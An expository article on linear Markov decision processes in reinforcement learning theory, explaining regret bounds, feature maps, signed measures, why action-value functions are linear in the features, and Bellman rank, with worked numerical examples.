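# Linear Markov decision processes: how linear transitions and rewards make function approximation tractable

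## Decision problems with too many states to tabulate

Linear Markov decision processes are models used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trying them and observing the results. The rewards and the probabilities of what happens next are linear functions of d known numbers that describe each situation and choice. Theorists study these models because the amount of data a learner needs to find a good strategy depends on d rather than on the number of situations. Linearity is a strong assumption, but without it the data needed can grow with the number of situations.

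### States, actions and values

An episodic Markov decision process (MDP) has S states, A actions and a fixed number H of steps per episode. At step h the decision-maker sees a state s, picks an action a, collects a reward r_h(s,a) between 0 and 1, and moves to a next state s′ drawn from the distribution P_h(·|s,a). "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. After H steps the episode ends and a new one starts.

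A policy π is a rule that names an action for every state at every step. Its value function V^π_h(s) is the expected total reward from step h to the end of the episode, starting in s and following π. The action-value function Q^π_h(s,a) is the same quantity when the first action is a, whatever π would have picked, and π takes over afterwards. The two satisfy a pair of equations that carry the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

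Q^π_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + E[V^π_{h+1}(s′)], with s′ distributed as P_h(·|s,a)

V^π_h(s) = Q^π_h(s, π_h(s)), with V^π_{H+1} = 0

For the best possible policy the second line changes to a maximum:

Q\*_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + E[V\*_{h+1}(s′)], V\*_h(s) = max_a Q\*_h(s,a)

There is a policy that is optimal from every state. At each step, it takes the action that maximises the reward plus the expected optimal value of the next state. Computing this sum from the next step's values is called a Bellman backup. Value iteration performs one backup per step, working backwards from h = H to h = 1.

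A machine has two states, working and worn, and an episode lasts three steps. Running the machine gives a reward of 1 if it is working and 0.4 if it is worn. Repairing it gives no reward and leaves it working at the next step. Running a working machine leaves it worn with probability 1/2, and a worn machine stays worn until it is repaired. Value iteration fills in this table from the top row down.

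| Step | Q\*(working, run) | Q\*(working, repair) | Q\*(worn, run) | Q\*(worn, repair) | V\*(working) | V\*(worn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.35 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.35 | 1.7 |

For instance, running a working machine at step 2 has value 1 + ½·1 + ½·0.4 = 1.7. The best policy repairs a worn machine at steps 1 and 2 but runs it at step 3, when no time remains to benefit from a repair. An operator who never repairs gets 2.25 from a machine that starts out working, 0.1 less than the optimum.

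### What the learner observes, and how to score it

Value iteration uses the probabilities P_h, but a learner does not know them and must work from observed transitions. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three ways to obtain these transitions. With a simulator (also called a "generative model"), the learner chooses any state and action and receives a random next state. In online learning, it plays K whole episodes, T = KH steps in all, and sees only the states its own actions lead to. In offline learning, it receives a fixed record of past decisions, such as a hospital's treatment files, and cannot collect more data. Someone else made those decisions under a policy that may be unknown.

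The sample complexity of a method is the number of observed transitions it needs to find, with high probability, a policy whose value is within ε of the best. For online learning theorists more often use regret, the total reward lost on the way:

Regret(K) = Σ_k [V\*_1(s_1^k) − V^{π_k}_1(s_1^k)]

Here s_1^k is the starting state of episode k and π_k is the policy the learner plays in it. If every episode starts with a working machine, the operator who never repairs has a regret of 100 after a thousand episodes, and this regret keeps growing in proportion to K. A learner that improves does better, and the usual goal is regret that grows like √K. Such a bound also gives a sample complexity. If the starting states always come from the same distribution, a policy picked at random from the K that the learner played falls short of the best by Regret(K)/K on average. With a regret of C√K, this average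 shortfall is C/√K, which falls to ε after C²/ε² episodes.

### The price of a table

The direct way to learn is to keep a separate estimate for every state, action and step, as in the table for the machine. The best achievable regret for this "tabular" approach is known up to logarithmic factors, and it grows with the number of states.

The lower limit has a complete proof by Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*. For any algorithm there is an MDP on which its expected regret is at least a constant times √(H³SAK), provided that K ≥ HSA and that H is at least about three times log S/log A. Since T = KH, this is the same as √(H²SAT). (Some authors, these among them, let T count episodes, which changes how the formula looks.)

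Their hard example works like a bank of nearly identical slot machines. The learner starts in a waiting state and chooses when to leave it. It then walks down a tree of states to a leaf, where one more action takes it to either a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step for the last part of the episode, or a bad state, which gives none. The two are equally likely, except that one combination of departure time, leaf and action raises the chance of the good state by a small amount Δ. There are roughly HSA combinations, and trying one gives no information about the rest. Detecting an advantage of Δ takes about 1/Δ² tries, so checking every combination takes about HSA/Δ² episodes. If Δ is near √(HSA/K), the learner runs out of episodes before it can be sure which combination is best. It loses about HΔ in a typical episode, so its total loss over K episodes is about K·H·√(HSA/K) = √(H³SAK).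 Chen and colleagues reach the same bound with S/2 copies of a two-state problem, where an episode in one copy gives no information about the others.

No better lower bound is possible, because *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm whose regret is at most min{√(SAH³K), HK}, up to logarithmic factors, for every K ≥ 1. This corresponds to SAH³/ε² episodes, or SAH⁴/ε² transitions, and even a simulator does not improve that order. Reaching the right states is thus a smaller part of the difficulty than one might expect. The learner has to learn about each of the SA state-action pairs separately at each step, so doubling the number of states doubles the data required.

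A Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, which makes about 10^172 arrangements. Jamieson puts the number of possible frames in an Atari video game near 10^60,000 in the lecture slides *Linear Function Approximation*. A robot arm with seven joints has a continuous range of positions and speeds, so S is infinite. Cutting each of the seven angles and seven speeds into a hundred intervals still leaves 10^28 states, and a simulator that produced a billion transitions a second would need some 300 billion years to visit each state once.

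The bound concerns the worst MDP with S states, in which the states have nothing in common, so it doesn't make Go unlearnable. Any method that works on Go must therefore exploit some similarity between positions, and a theory of such methods has to specify that similarity.

### Features and regression

Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, draw the line in the same place: tables for finite problems of moderate size, function approximation for large or continuous ones. In the linear version somebody supplies a feature map φ, a function that turns each state-action pair into a vector of d numbers. For the robot arm these might be angles, speeds and their products; they can also be the output of a neural network that someone trained earlier. The learner then looks for weights w_h such that

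Q_h(s,a) ≈ φ(s,a)ᵀw_h

so that d numbers per step stand in for SA table entries. A table is the special case d = SA, in which φ(s,a) has a 1 in the slot for that pair and 0 everywhere else.

Finding weights from examples is a solved problem. Given n feature vectors φ_i with observed labels y_i, ridge regression returns

ŵ = Λ⁻¹ Σ_i φ_i y_i, where Λ = λI + Σ_i φ_iφ_iᵀ

which minimises the sum of squared errors plus a penalty λ‖w‖². The penalty keeps Λ invertible when the data miss some directions of feature space. With d = 1 and every φ_i equal to 1, the formula is Σy_i/(n + λ), an ordinary average pulled slightly towards zero. The number of states appears nowhere.

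When an episode has a single step, the problem is a linear bandit, a choice among actions whose average rewards are linear in known features. The best algorithms for it have regret of order d√T, regardless of the size of S. Replacing each exact backup with a regression might extend this result to longer episodes, but Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that naively carrying over the bandit algorithms gives regret exponential in H.

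### Why learning to act is harder than fitting

Part of the difficulty is that, unlike in ordinary regression, the learner isn't given the correct labels. It labels a transition from (s,a) to s′ with r_h(s,a) + max_{a′} φ(s′,a′)ᵀŵ_{h+1}, which contains its own estimate for the next step, along with any errors in that estimate.

Jamieson bounds the value lost through errors in the learner's estimates. Let Q̂_h be the learner's estimate at step h, and let π̂ be the policy that takes the action maximising Q̂_h at each step. Let ζ_h be the largest gap, over all states and actions, between Q̂_h and the exact Bellman optimality backup of Q̂_{h+1}. Then the value of π̂ is at most 2(ζ_1 + … + ζ_H) below the optimum.

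The proof splits the shortfall V\* − V^π̂ into V\* − V̂ and V̂ − V^π̂. For the first term, V̂_h(s) is at least the estimate for the action the optimal policy takes, so V\*_h − V̂_h is at most ζ_h plus the expected value of the same difference one step later under the optimal policy. Unrolling this to the end of the episode gives the sum of the ζ_h. The same recursion under π̂ gives the same sum for the second term.

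The errors add up across steps, but each ζ_h can itself be large, because it is the largest gap over *all* state-action pairs and regression keeps the error small only where there are data. Suppose d = 1, all true values are 0, and at each step the data come only from a state with feature ½, which leads to a state with feature 1. If the fitted weight at step h+1 is wrong by e, the label at step h is also wrong by e. Fitting that label with a feature of ½ gives a weight that is wrong by 2e, ignoring the penalty. Over twenty steps, the original error grows by a factor of about a million. Since averaging shrinks noise only like 1/√n, offsetting that growth takes about a trillion times as much data.

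The exact backup of Q̂_{h+1} may not be linear in φ, in which case no choice of weights can represent it exactly, however much data is available. Linearity depends on the transition probabilities, so the feature map alone cannot guarantee it.

The other difficulty is that the data depend on the policy. An operator who never repairs the machine never observes what a repair does. A learner that always takes the action with the highest estimate can also miss what it needs to observe. If a few poor draws make a good action look bad, the learner stops taking it, and no later observation corrects the mistake. The learner therefore has to explore deliberately, which gives up some reward. Textbook error bounds for regression also assume that the quantity to be fitted was fixed before the data were collected. That assumption fails here because the data that produced ŵ_{h+1} overlap with the data in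 the regression at step h.

Some problems still take exponentially many samples even when Q\* is linear in φ. A linear MDP also restricts the transitions, so that every Bellman backup is linear in the features.

We need two mathematical concepts to state that restriction. Both concern P_h, which is a matrix with SA rows and S columns when there are finitely many states. The rank of a matrix is the smallest d for which the matrix can be written as a matrix with d columns times a matrix with d rows. For example, a transition matrix with a million rows has rank at most 3 if every row is a weighted average of the same three probability distributions.

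A signed measure assigns a number to each set of states and, like a probability, adds up over disjoint sets, but its values can be negative and its total need not be 1. For the machine's two states, a mass of 1.5 on working and −0.5 on worn is a signed measure. Averaging it with the signed measure that puts −0.5 on working and 1.5 on worn gives each state probability ½.

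## What linear transitions and rewards mean

An MDP is linear in a feature map φ if its transition probabilities and its rewards are both linear functions of φ(s,a). Written out, there must exist for every step h a list of d signed measures μ_h = (μ_h^(1), …, μ_h^(d)) on the states, and a vector θ_h of d weights, such that for every state s and action a

P_h(·|s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a), μ_h(·)⟩ = Σ_i φ_i(s,a) μ_h^(i)(·)

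r_h(s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a), θ_h⟩

Angle brackets stand for the inner product. The learner knows φ but not μ_h or θ_h. Jin and colleagues use this definition and also limit the sizes of φ, μ_h and θ_h.

For any set B of next states, the probability of landing in B is a weighted sum of the d numbers μ_h^(i)(B), with weights the learner knows. Every state-action pair uses the same d measures, so a transition from one pair can help estimate the distributions for others. A tabular model instead gives each pair its own separate distribution.

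The transitions and rewards are linear in φ, which can depend on the raw state in any way, including nonlinearly. The definition also doesn't restrict the policy.

### The transition table as a product

With finitely many states, let Φ be the SA-by-d matrix whose rows are the feature vectors, and let M_h be the d-by-S matrix whose i-th row lists the mass that μ_h^(i) puts on each state. The definition then becomes

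P_h = Φ M_h and r_h = Φ θ_h

so P_h has rank at most d, as Brantley and Kakade point out in their course slides *Linear MDPs*. A single column of P_h holds the chance of reaching one particular next state from each of the SA pairs. The MDP is linear in φ exactly when each of these S columns, and the reward, is a linear combination of the d columns of Φ. A low rank is therefore not enough. The learner also needs to have the right Φ in hand, and when it doesn't, the model is a low-rank MDP and a harder problem.

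Suppose an MDP has 1,000 states and two actions, with the same transitions and rewards at every step. Let μ₁ be the uniform distribution on states 1 to 500 and μ₂ the uniform distribution on states 501 to 1,000. Each state-action pair has a known number p between 0 and 1, and its feature vector is φ(s,a) = (1−p, p). With θ = (0, 1), the reward is p. A pair with p = 0.3 has reward 0.3 and leads to states 1 to 500 with probability 0.7, so each of those states has probability 0.7/500 = 0.0014 and each of the others has probability 0.3/500 = 0.0006.

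| Object | Size | Number of entries | Does the learner know it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Φ (features) | 2,000 × 2 | 4,000 | yes |
| M (measures) | 2 × 1,000 | 2,000 | no |
| θ (reward weights) | 2 | 2 | no |
| P = ΦM (transitions) | 2,000 × 1,000 | 2,000,000 | no |

All 2,000 rows of P are weighted averages of the same two rows, so P has rank 2, or rank 1 if p is the same for every pair.

### How much stays unknown

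The factorisation cuts the unknown transition entries in this example from two million to two thousand, but that number still grows with the number of states. Yang and Wang (2019), in *Sample-Optimal Parametric Q-Learning Using Linearly Additive Features*, count S × d unknown parameters in the transition model, a number that can be arbitrarily large even when d is 2. If the states form a continuum, each measure is infinite-dimensional.

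Suppose the example had a billion states, half of them under μ₁ and half under μ₂, in an order the learner couldn't guess. After a million transitions, the learner has seen at most one state in a thousand. It can't tell which of the two measures covers any other state, so its estimate of M is a guess almost everywhere. Jin and colleagues make the general point that when there are infinitely many states, no algorithm can guarantee from finitely many samples that its estimate of P_h is close to the truth in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set.

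A learner that succeeds in a linear MDP must therefore do so without learning the transition probabilities. As Chen, Choudhary and Gopakumar (2022) state in *Linear MDPs I*, the learner never tries to estimate μ_h, whose existence matters only in the analysis. The unknown coefficients in the transition model are whole measures, although many people new to the model read "known features, unknown coefficients" as a regression with d numerical coefficients and so expect the learner to estimate them.

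### Familiar models that are linear MDPs

Every finite MDP is a linear MDP with d at most SA, as Krishnamurthy (2022) notes in the lecture *Exploration with linear function approximation*. The features can be a table with one slot per state-action pair (d = SA), where each slot's measure is that pair's next-state distribution and its weight is that pair's reward. The definition restricts the MDP only when d is smaller than SA. Because the definition covers every finite MDP, *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) adopts linear MDPs as its general setting without loss of generality. It also shows that using a mask m(s,a) to divert some pairs to an extra state adds only one dimension, since the features become (mφ, 1−m).

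The repairable machine described earlier has four state-action pairs but needs only d = 3. Its features can be the chance that the machine is working at the next step, the chance that it is worn, and the reward. Two features are not enough, because the reward is not a linear combination of the two chances. The same construction gives any finite MDP a feature map with d = S + 1, but a learner who had that map would already know every transition probability. A feature map φ can encode anything from no knowledge of the problem to complete knowledge of it. In the 1,000-state example, φ encodes the number p for each pair.

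**Features in the probability simplex.** Suppose the d entries of every φ(s,a) are non-negative and sum to 1, and the μ_h^(i) are probability distributions. We can then sample the next state in two stages: pick an index i with probability φ_i(s,a), then draw s′ from μ_h^(i). The 1,000-state example has this form. Brantley and Kakade compare this case to a topic model with known mixture weights and unknown topics. Researchers still often assume this narrower form, as in *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (2025).

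In soft state aggregation, an older model that Yang and Wang trace to 1995 work by Singh and colleagues, the index i stands for a hidden "meta-state". Each state is a mixture of a few meta-states, and each meta-state has its own distribution over next states. If every mixture puts all its weight on one meta-state, the model sorts the state-action pairs into d groups whose members behave identically. Yang and Wang's version is more general, because its features can describe actions as well as states and don't have to be probabilities.

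**Linear bandits.** With H = 1 the transitions never matter and only r = ⟨φ, θ⟩ remains.

### Why the measures may be signed

Someone else might describe the 1,000-state example with the features φ′(s,a) = (1, p), a constant and the number p. The transitions are the same as before, but they now read

P(·|s,a) = μ₁ + p(μ₂ − μ₁)

The two measures are now μ₁ and μ₂ − μ₁. The second puts a mass of −1/500 on each lower state and +1/500 on each upper one. Its total mass is 0, so it isn't a probability distribution. It describes how the distribution shifts as p increases.

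More generally, for any invertible d-by-d matrix A, replacing φ by Aφ, μ_h by (Aᵀ)⁻¹μ_h, and θ_h by (Aᵀ)⁻¹θ_h leaves P_h and r_h unchanged, because the matrices cancel in the inner product. In the example, A has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). A definition that allowed only probability measures would allow the features (1−p, p) but rule out (1, p), although both describe the same MDP and carry the same information.

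A change of basis does not always remove the negative masses from the signed measures, but Yang and Wang give a condition under which it does. The condition requires d state-action pairs, called anchors, such that every feature vector is a weighted average of theirs. A linear change of φ then turns the anchors' feature vectors into the d unit vectors, every other feature vector into a list of probabilities, and the measures into the anchors' next-state distributions. When d = 2, a finite problem always has anchors, because the feature vectors lie on a segment and the pairs at its two ends are anchors.

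They can be missing when d ≥ 3. For example, a piece moves among four positions on a ring, numbered clockwise. At each step it stays put or moves one place clockwise, with probability ½ each. The positions have features (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1), (1, −1, 0) and (1, 0, −1). The first measure puts ¼ on every position. The second puts +¼ on positions 1 and 2 and −¼ on 3 and 4, and the third puts +¼ on positions 2 and 3 and −¼ on 1 and 4. Weighting the measures by position 1's features and adding them gives ½ on positions 1 and 2 and 0 elsewhere, which matches the transition probabilities from position 1. The other three positions also match, so d = 3 suffices to represent the transitions.

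Mixtures of three probability distributions can't reproduce these transitions. Positions 1 and 3 have no next position in common, so no distribution can contribute to both, and one of the two must use only a single distribution. The same holds for positions 2 and 4. The two distributions used this way can't contribute to any other position, because each covers exactly the two next positions in its own row. The remaining two positions would have to share the third distribution, but their next-state probabilities differ. A model restricted to probability distributions therefore needs d = 4 here, the same as a table.

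The gap affects the guarantees. Yang and Wang remark that one can always add features until there are enough anchors, but the amount of data their best algorithm needs then depends on the number of anchors. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2022) allows signed kernels in a broader family of transition models for a similar reason. Some families have a compact description only if it includes kernels that are not probabilities.

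### Constraints on the features

Whatever signs the measures have, the result must be a probability distribution for every pair. Write μ_h(𝒮) for the vector of total masses that the d measures give to the whole state space 𝒮. Jin and colleagues record two constraints:

φ(s,a)ᵀμ_h(𝒮) = 1 for every pair (s,a)

φ(s,a)ᵀμ_h(B) ≥ 0 for every pair (s,a) and every measurable set B of states

Both follow from the definition, since the left-hand sides are the probabilities of 𝒮 and of B. In matrix terms, ΦM_h must have no negative entries and each of its rows must sum to 1, a property that *The Dually Flat Geometry of Planning as Inference* (2026) calls "row-stochastic".

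The vector μ_h(𝒮) doesn't depend on the state-action pair, so the equality forces all feature vectors onto one hyperplane, a flat surface of dimension d − 1 that misses the origin. In the 1,000-state example, μ(𝒮) = (1, 1), and the features lie on the line where the two coordinates add up to 1. The features (1, p) lie on the line where the first coordinate equals 1. No feature vector can therefore be zero or twice another. Some linear combination of the features must also be constant over all pairs.

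One can check this condition before collecting any data, and it's easy to violate. Chen, Choudhary and Gopakumar illustrate linear MDPs with a self-driving car whose state x is the number of cars in view, from 1 to 100, and whose action a is the gear, from 0 to 4. They propose the features φ = (x, a), with a reward θ₁x + θ₂a. The reward is linear in these features, but no transition probabilities can be. The vector for x = 2 in gear 0 is twice the vector for x = 1 in gear 0, so its next-state probabilities would sum to twice as much, and both sums must be 1. Adding a constant feature removes that obstacle, but for any fixed gear, the chance of seeing 50 cars at the next step would still have to change linearly with the current number of cars, when one would expect it to peak near 50.

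The inequality limits how negative the measures can be. If the 1,000-state example contains pairs with p = 0 and p = 1, each measure is the next-state distribution of some pair, so it can't be negative anywhere. If every p lies between 0.2 and 0.8, the mass μ₁ gives a set can be negative, as long as its magnitude is at most a quarter of the mass μ₂ gives that set. Features in the simplex therefore don't guarantee that the measures are probability measures.

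These constraints distinguish linear MDPs from linear bandits, even though both use the same reward formula. A bandit's features can be any bounded vectors, but a linear MDP's features must lie on the hyperplane when H is at least 2, because transitions then matter. Jin and colleagues observe that the standard hard examples for linear bandits don't have this structure, so lower bounds for bandits do not carry over directly.

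### Where the model came from

Jin and colleagues attribute the model to two older papers, but neither assumes linear transitions. Bradtke and Barto (1996), in *Linear Least-Squares Algorithms for Temporal Difference Learning*, studied how to estimate the value of one fixed policy when that value is linear in known features of the state. They replaced small incremental corrections with a least-squares fit and proved that the estimates converge. Their proofs require as many independent features as there are nonterminal states, and with that many features every value function is linear in them.

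Melo and Ribeiro (2007), in *Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, moved to action-value functions and infinitely many states. They looked for a good approximation to Q\* among the linear combinations of a fixed set of features, without assuming that Q\* was such a combination. Under conditions on the features and on how the learner visits states, their algorithm converges, and they bound its final error by a multiple of the error of a projection of Q\* onto the set of these combinations. The approximation is linear, but the transitions and rewards need not be.

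In their 2019 paper, Yang and Wang moved the linear assumption to the transition probabilities, writing P(s′|s,a) as a sum of d products, each of a known function of (s,a) and an unknown function of s′. They worked with a simulator and discounted rewards over an infinite horizon, and they did not assume that the reward function was linear. Later that year, Jin and colleagues dropped the simulator and used the version given at the start of this section, with episodes, linear rewards, measures that change from step to step and possibly infinitely many states. Recent work such as *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) credits the framework to both 2019 papers.

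### The linear mixture model

Linear MDPs are easily confused with linear mixture MDPs, in which P(s′|s,a) = ⟨φ(s′|s,a), θ⟩. Here the learner knows features that depend on the next state too, and the only unknown is a single vector θ of d numbers. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Feature Mapping* (2020) calls this model a linear kernel MDP. A typical case is an engineer who has d complete simulators of a factory and believes that the real factory is a fixed blend of them in unknown proportions. Those d proportions determine every transition probability, so in this model the learner *can* estimate all the transitions.

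For a given d, neither linear MDPs nor linear mixtures contain the other class. A single known rule that sends each state to a different next state is a linear mixture with d = 1, but its transition matrix has rank S, so a linear MDP would need d ≥ S. Conversely, the 1,000-state example needs 2,000 parameters as a linear mixture, one for each entry of M, and a tabular MDP needs S²A parameters as a linear mixture but only d = SA as a linear MDP. The two models overlap when the learner also knows features ψ(s′) of the next state and P(s′|s,a) = ψ(s′)ᵀWφ(s,a) for an unknown matrix W. If the learner in the example knew which states belong to which half, and that next states are uniform within each half, W would have four entries.

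## Why the value of every policy is linear in the features

In a linear MDP, the expected value of the next state is linear in φ(s,a) for any value function. The reward is also linear in φ(s,a), so Q^π is linear in φ for every policy π. This explains how a learner can succeed without knowing the transition probabilities.

### The expected value of the next state

Take any bounded function V on the states. For every state-action pair and every step h,

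E[V(s′)] = ⟨φ(s,a), ∫V dμ_h⟩, with s′ distributed as P_h(·|s,a)

where ∫V dμ_h is the vector of d numbers whose i-th entry is ∫V dμ_h^(i). To prove this, write the expectation as an integral, substitute the definition of a linear MDP, and move φ_i(s,a) out of the integral, which is allowed because it doesn't depend on s′:

E[V(s′)] = ∫ V(s′) P_h(ds′|s,a)

= ∫ V(s′) Σ_i φ_i(s,a) μ_h^(i)(ds′)

= Σ_i φ_i(s,a) ∫ V(s′) μ_h^(i)(ds′)

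The integrals are finite because V is bounded and each measure has finite mass. With finitely many states, the proof follows from the associativity of matrix multiplication, P_hV = (ΦM_h)V = Φ(M_hV), where M_hV is a column of d numbers.

In the 1,000-state example, let V be 1 on the states whose number is prime and 0 on the others. There are 95 primes up to 500 and 73 between 501 and 1,000, so ∫V dμ = (95/500, 73/500) = (0.19, 0.146). A pair with number p therefore leads to a prime-numbered state with probability 0.19(1−p) + 0.146p = 0.19 − 0.044p. This probability is linear in the features, although they contain no information about primes.

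The proof uses nothing about V except that it is bounded. This matters because the value functions that a learner works with are usually not linear. Even V\* contains a maximum over actions. A learner that explores often adds an exploration bonus, an amount that is larger where data are scarce, and caps the result at H, since no episode can pay more than that:

V̂(s) = min{H, max_a [φ(s,a)ᵀŵ + β√(φ(s,a)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ(s,a))]}

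Here β is a constant that sets the size of the bonus. Jamieson, in *Linear MDPs and Online RL*, compares the lemma with Bellman completeness, the weaker assumption that the backup of any linear action-value function is also linear. Unlike the lemma, completeness doesn't guarantee that the backup of V̂ is linear, because it covers the maximum but not the bonus or the cap.

Jin and colleagues remark that their analysis needs the lemma only for functions of the form V̂, which is a weaker requirement than linear transitions. *Online RL in Linearly $q^\pi$-Realizable MDPs* (Weisz, György and Szepesvári, 2023) defines a linear MDP by the lemma's conclusion, for all bounded V, and leaves out the measures. With finitely many states, this definition agrees with the one that uses measures. If V is 1 at a single state x and 0 elsewhere, then E[V(s′)] is P_h(x|s,a), which must therefore be linear in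 φ.

### From one step to a whole policy

Adding the reward ⟨φ(s,a), θ_h⟩ to the expected value gives the full Bellman backup:

r_h(s,a) + E[V(s′)] = ⟨φ(s,a), θ_h + ∫V dμ_h⟩

Now fix a policy π and work backwards from the end of the episode. After the last step V^π_{H+1} = 0, so Q^π_H = r_H, which is linear with weights θ_H. At any earlier step, V^π_{h+1} is bounded because at most H − h rewards remain and none exceeds 1. The backup formula then gives

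Q^π_h(s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a), w^π_h⟩, where w^π_h = θ_h + ∫V^π_{h+1} dμ_h

The value V^π_h(s) = Q^π_h(s, π_h(s)) is bounded as well, so the argument repeats down to step 1.

The induction needs only that V^π_{h+1} is bounded, so Q^π_h is linear even if V^π_{h+1} varies irregularly from state to state. The policy π may choose actions at random, but its choice at step h+1 must not depend on s_h or a_h. Otherwise V^π_{h+1} would vary with the pair (s,a), and the integral would no longer be the same vector for every pair. The optimal policy depends only on the current state and the step, so Q\* is linear too.

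In the 1,000-state example the reward is p, so Q\*_H = p. Suppose that the better of the two actions in each state has a p that averages 0.6 over states 1 to 500 and 0.9 over states 501 to 1,000. Then ∫V\*_H dμ = (0.6, 0.9), and adding θ = (0, 1) gives the weights (0.6, 1.9) at step H−1. The value is 0.6(1−p) + 1.9p = 0.6 + 1.3p. It increases with p, so the better action is the same as before, and the calculation continues:

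| Step | Weights w | Q\*(s,a) | Average of V\* over states 1–500 | Average of V\* over states 501–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | (0, 1) | p | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| H−1 | (0.6, 1.9) | 0.6 + 1.3p | 1.38 | 1.77 |
| H−2 | (1.38, 2.77) | 1.38 + 1.39p | 2.214 | 2.631 |

Different policies have different weights. If the worse actions have averages of 0.3 and 0.4, the policy that always takes them has weights (0.3, 1.4) at step H−1 and the value 0.3 + 1.1p. With two actions in each of 1,000 states, there are 2^1000 ways to act at each step, and the action-value function of each is a straight line in p.

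Linear rewards are convenient but not essential. Yang and Wang assume only linear transitions and show that Q^π is a linear combination of the features φ and the reward function, so a known nonlinear reward can be handled by adding it as one extra feature.

### What the learner has to estimate

The d weights per step represent Q^π exactly, so the example needs two numbers per step instead of 2,000, and would still need only two with a billion states. The lemma also removes one of the obstacles to learning by regression. When the learner labels a past transition with its reward plus V̂_{h+1}(s′), the average label for each state-action pair is linear in φ, so some weight vector fits these averages exactly. The only unknowns are the d numbers in ∫V̂_{h+1} dμ_h, for the one function V̂_{h+1} that the learner is using.

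These d numbers are much easier to estimate than the transition probabilities. In the billion-state version of the example, we would still know almost nothing about those probabilities after observing a million transitions. Suppose half of those transitions come from pairs with p = 0 and half from pairs with p = 1. For a fixed V between 0 and 1, the average of V over the 500,000 next states from the first group estimates ∫V dμ₁ with a standard error of at most 0.5/√500,000, or about 0.0007.

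The estimate is accurate for a V fixed in advance, but it can't be accurate for all V at once. If V is 1 on the states the learner saw and 0 elsewhere, the observed average is 1, but the true average is at most 0.001, because 500,000 draws reach at most that share of the 500 million states under μ₁. This matters because V̂_{h+1} depends on the data. But ŵ, Λ and β determine V̂, so it comes from a far smaller family than the set of all functions. Jin and colleagues prove that the regression estimate is accurate for the whole family simultaneously.

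Planning in a linear MDP can still require a lot of computation, because even when μ_h is known, computing ∫V_{h+1} dμ_h means summing over all next states and maximising over actions in each.

### Where a policy leads

The same factorisation describes the states that a policy reaches. Write E_π for the average over episodes in which the learner follows π. For any set B of states,

P_π(s_{h+1} ∈ B) = E_π[P_h(B|s_h,a_h)] = ⟨E_π[φ(s_h,a_h)], μ_h(B)⟩

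The measures don't depend on π, so the vector E_π[φ(s_h,a_h)] alone determines the distribution of the next state. In the example, a policy whose actions at step h have an average p of 0.7 leads to states 1 to 500 with probability 0.3. Any other policy with the same average p at step h produces the same next-state distribution, even if the two policies never take the same action.

These d-vectors follow a recursion of their own. *Instance-Dependent Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Linear MDPs via Online Experiment Design* (2022) derives it by averaging φ over the next state's distribution:

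E_π[φ_{h+1}] = T_π E_π[φ_h], where T_π = ∫ φ(s, π_{h+1}(s)) μ_h(ds)ᵀ

T_π is a d-by-d matrix, however many states there are. Under the optimal policy in the example, if the average of p is p̄ at one step, it is 0.6(1−p̄) + 0.9p̄ = 0.6 + 0.3p̄ at the next. Starting from p = 0.5 with three steps left, the averages are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.825. The reward at each step is p, so the expected total reward is their sum, 2.075. The backward calculation in the table gives the same total, 1.38 + 1.39 × 0.5 = 2.075.

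Huang, Chen and Jiang (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in Low-Rank MDPs with Density Features*, study the reverse case, in which the learner knows the measures μ_h but not φ. The learner can still estimate where each policy leads, but the data it needs grow with the number of actions and the logarithm of the number of policies considered. Some such dependence is unavoidable, because μ_h describes the possible next states but not which actions lead to them.

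### Bellman rank

Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016), in *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable*, had already found a reason why d-dimensional summaries of this kind make learning possible. Their learner starts with a list of candidate action-value functions. To test a candidate f at step h, it follows some policy π for h−1 steps and then takes the actions that f rates highest. The average Bellman error of f under π is the average of

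f(s_h,a_h) − r_h − f(s_{h+1},a_{h+1})

The average Bellman error of Q\* is zero for every policy π. Each step h has a matrix of average Bellman errors, with one row for each policy π that is greedy for some candidate and one column for each candidate f. The Bellman rank is the largest rank among these H matrices.

In a linear MDP the Bellman rank is at most d. Let b_f(s) be the expected error of f when s_h = s. It depends on f but not on π, because π has stopped acting by step h. Averaging b_f over the distribution of s_h gives

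error of f under π = ⟨E_π[φ(s_{h−1},a_{h−1})], ∫b_f dμ_{h−1}⟩

The first vector depends only on π, the second depends only on f, and both have d entries, so the matrix has rank at most d. At step 1 the rank is at most 1, because every policy faces the same distribution of states. The candidates need not be linear, and the learner need not know φ. The formal proof by Jiang and colleagues covers only features and measures that are probabilities, but the calculation above also works for signed measures.

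Brantley and Kakade use a variant in which π also chooses the action at step h. This variant does require the candidates to be linear in φ, and the second vector is the difference between the candidate's weights and its backup's weights. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses the same variant and interprets the rank as the number of directions in which a new policy's state distribution can surprise the learner.

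The OLIVE algorithm uses this limit. In each round it plays the greedy policy of the surviving candidate with the highest predicted total reward. If Q\* is on the list, it always survives, so this prediction is never below the optimal total reward. If the policy's total reward matches the prediction, the policy is optimal and OLIVE stops. Otherwise the candidate has a nonzero error at some step under its own policy, and OLIVE discards every candidate with a nonzero error at that step under that policy.

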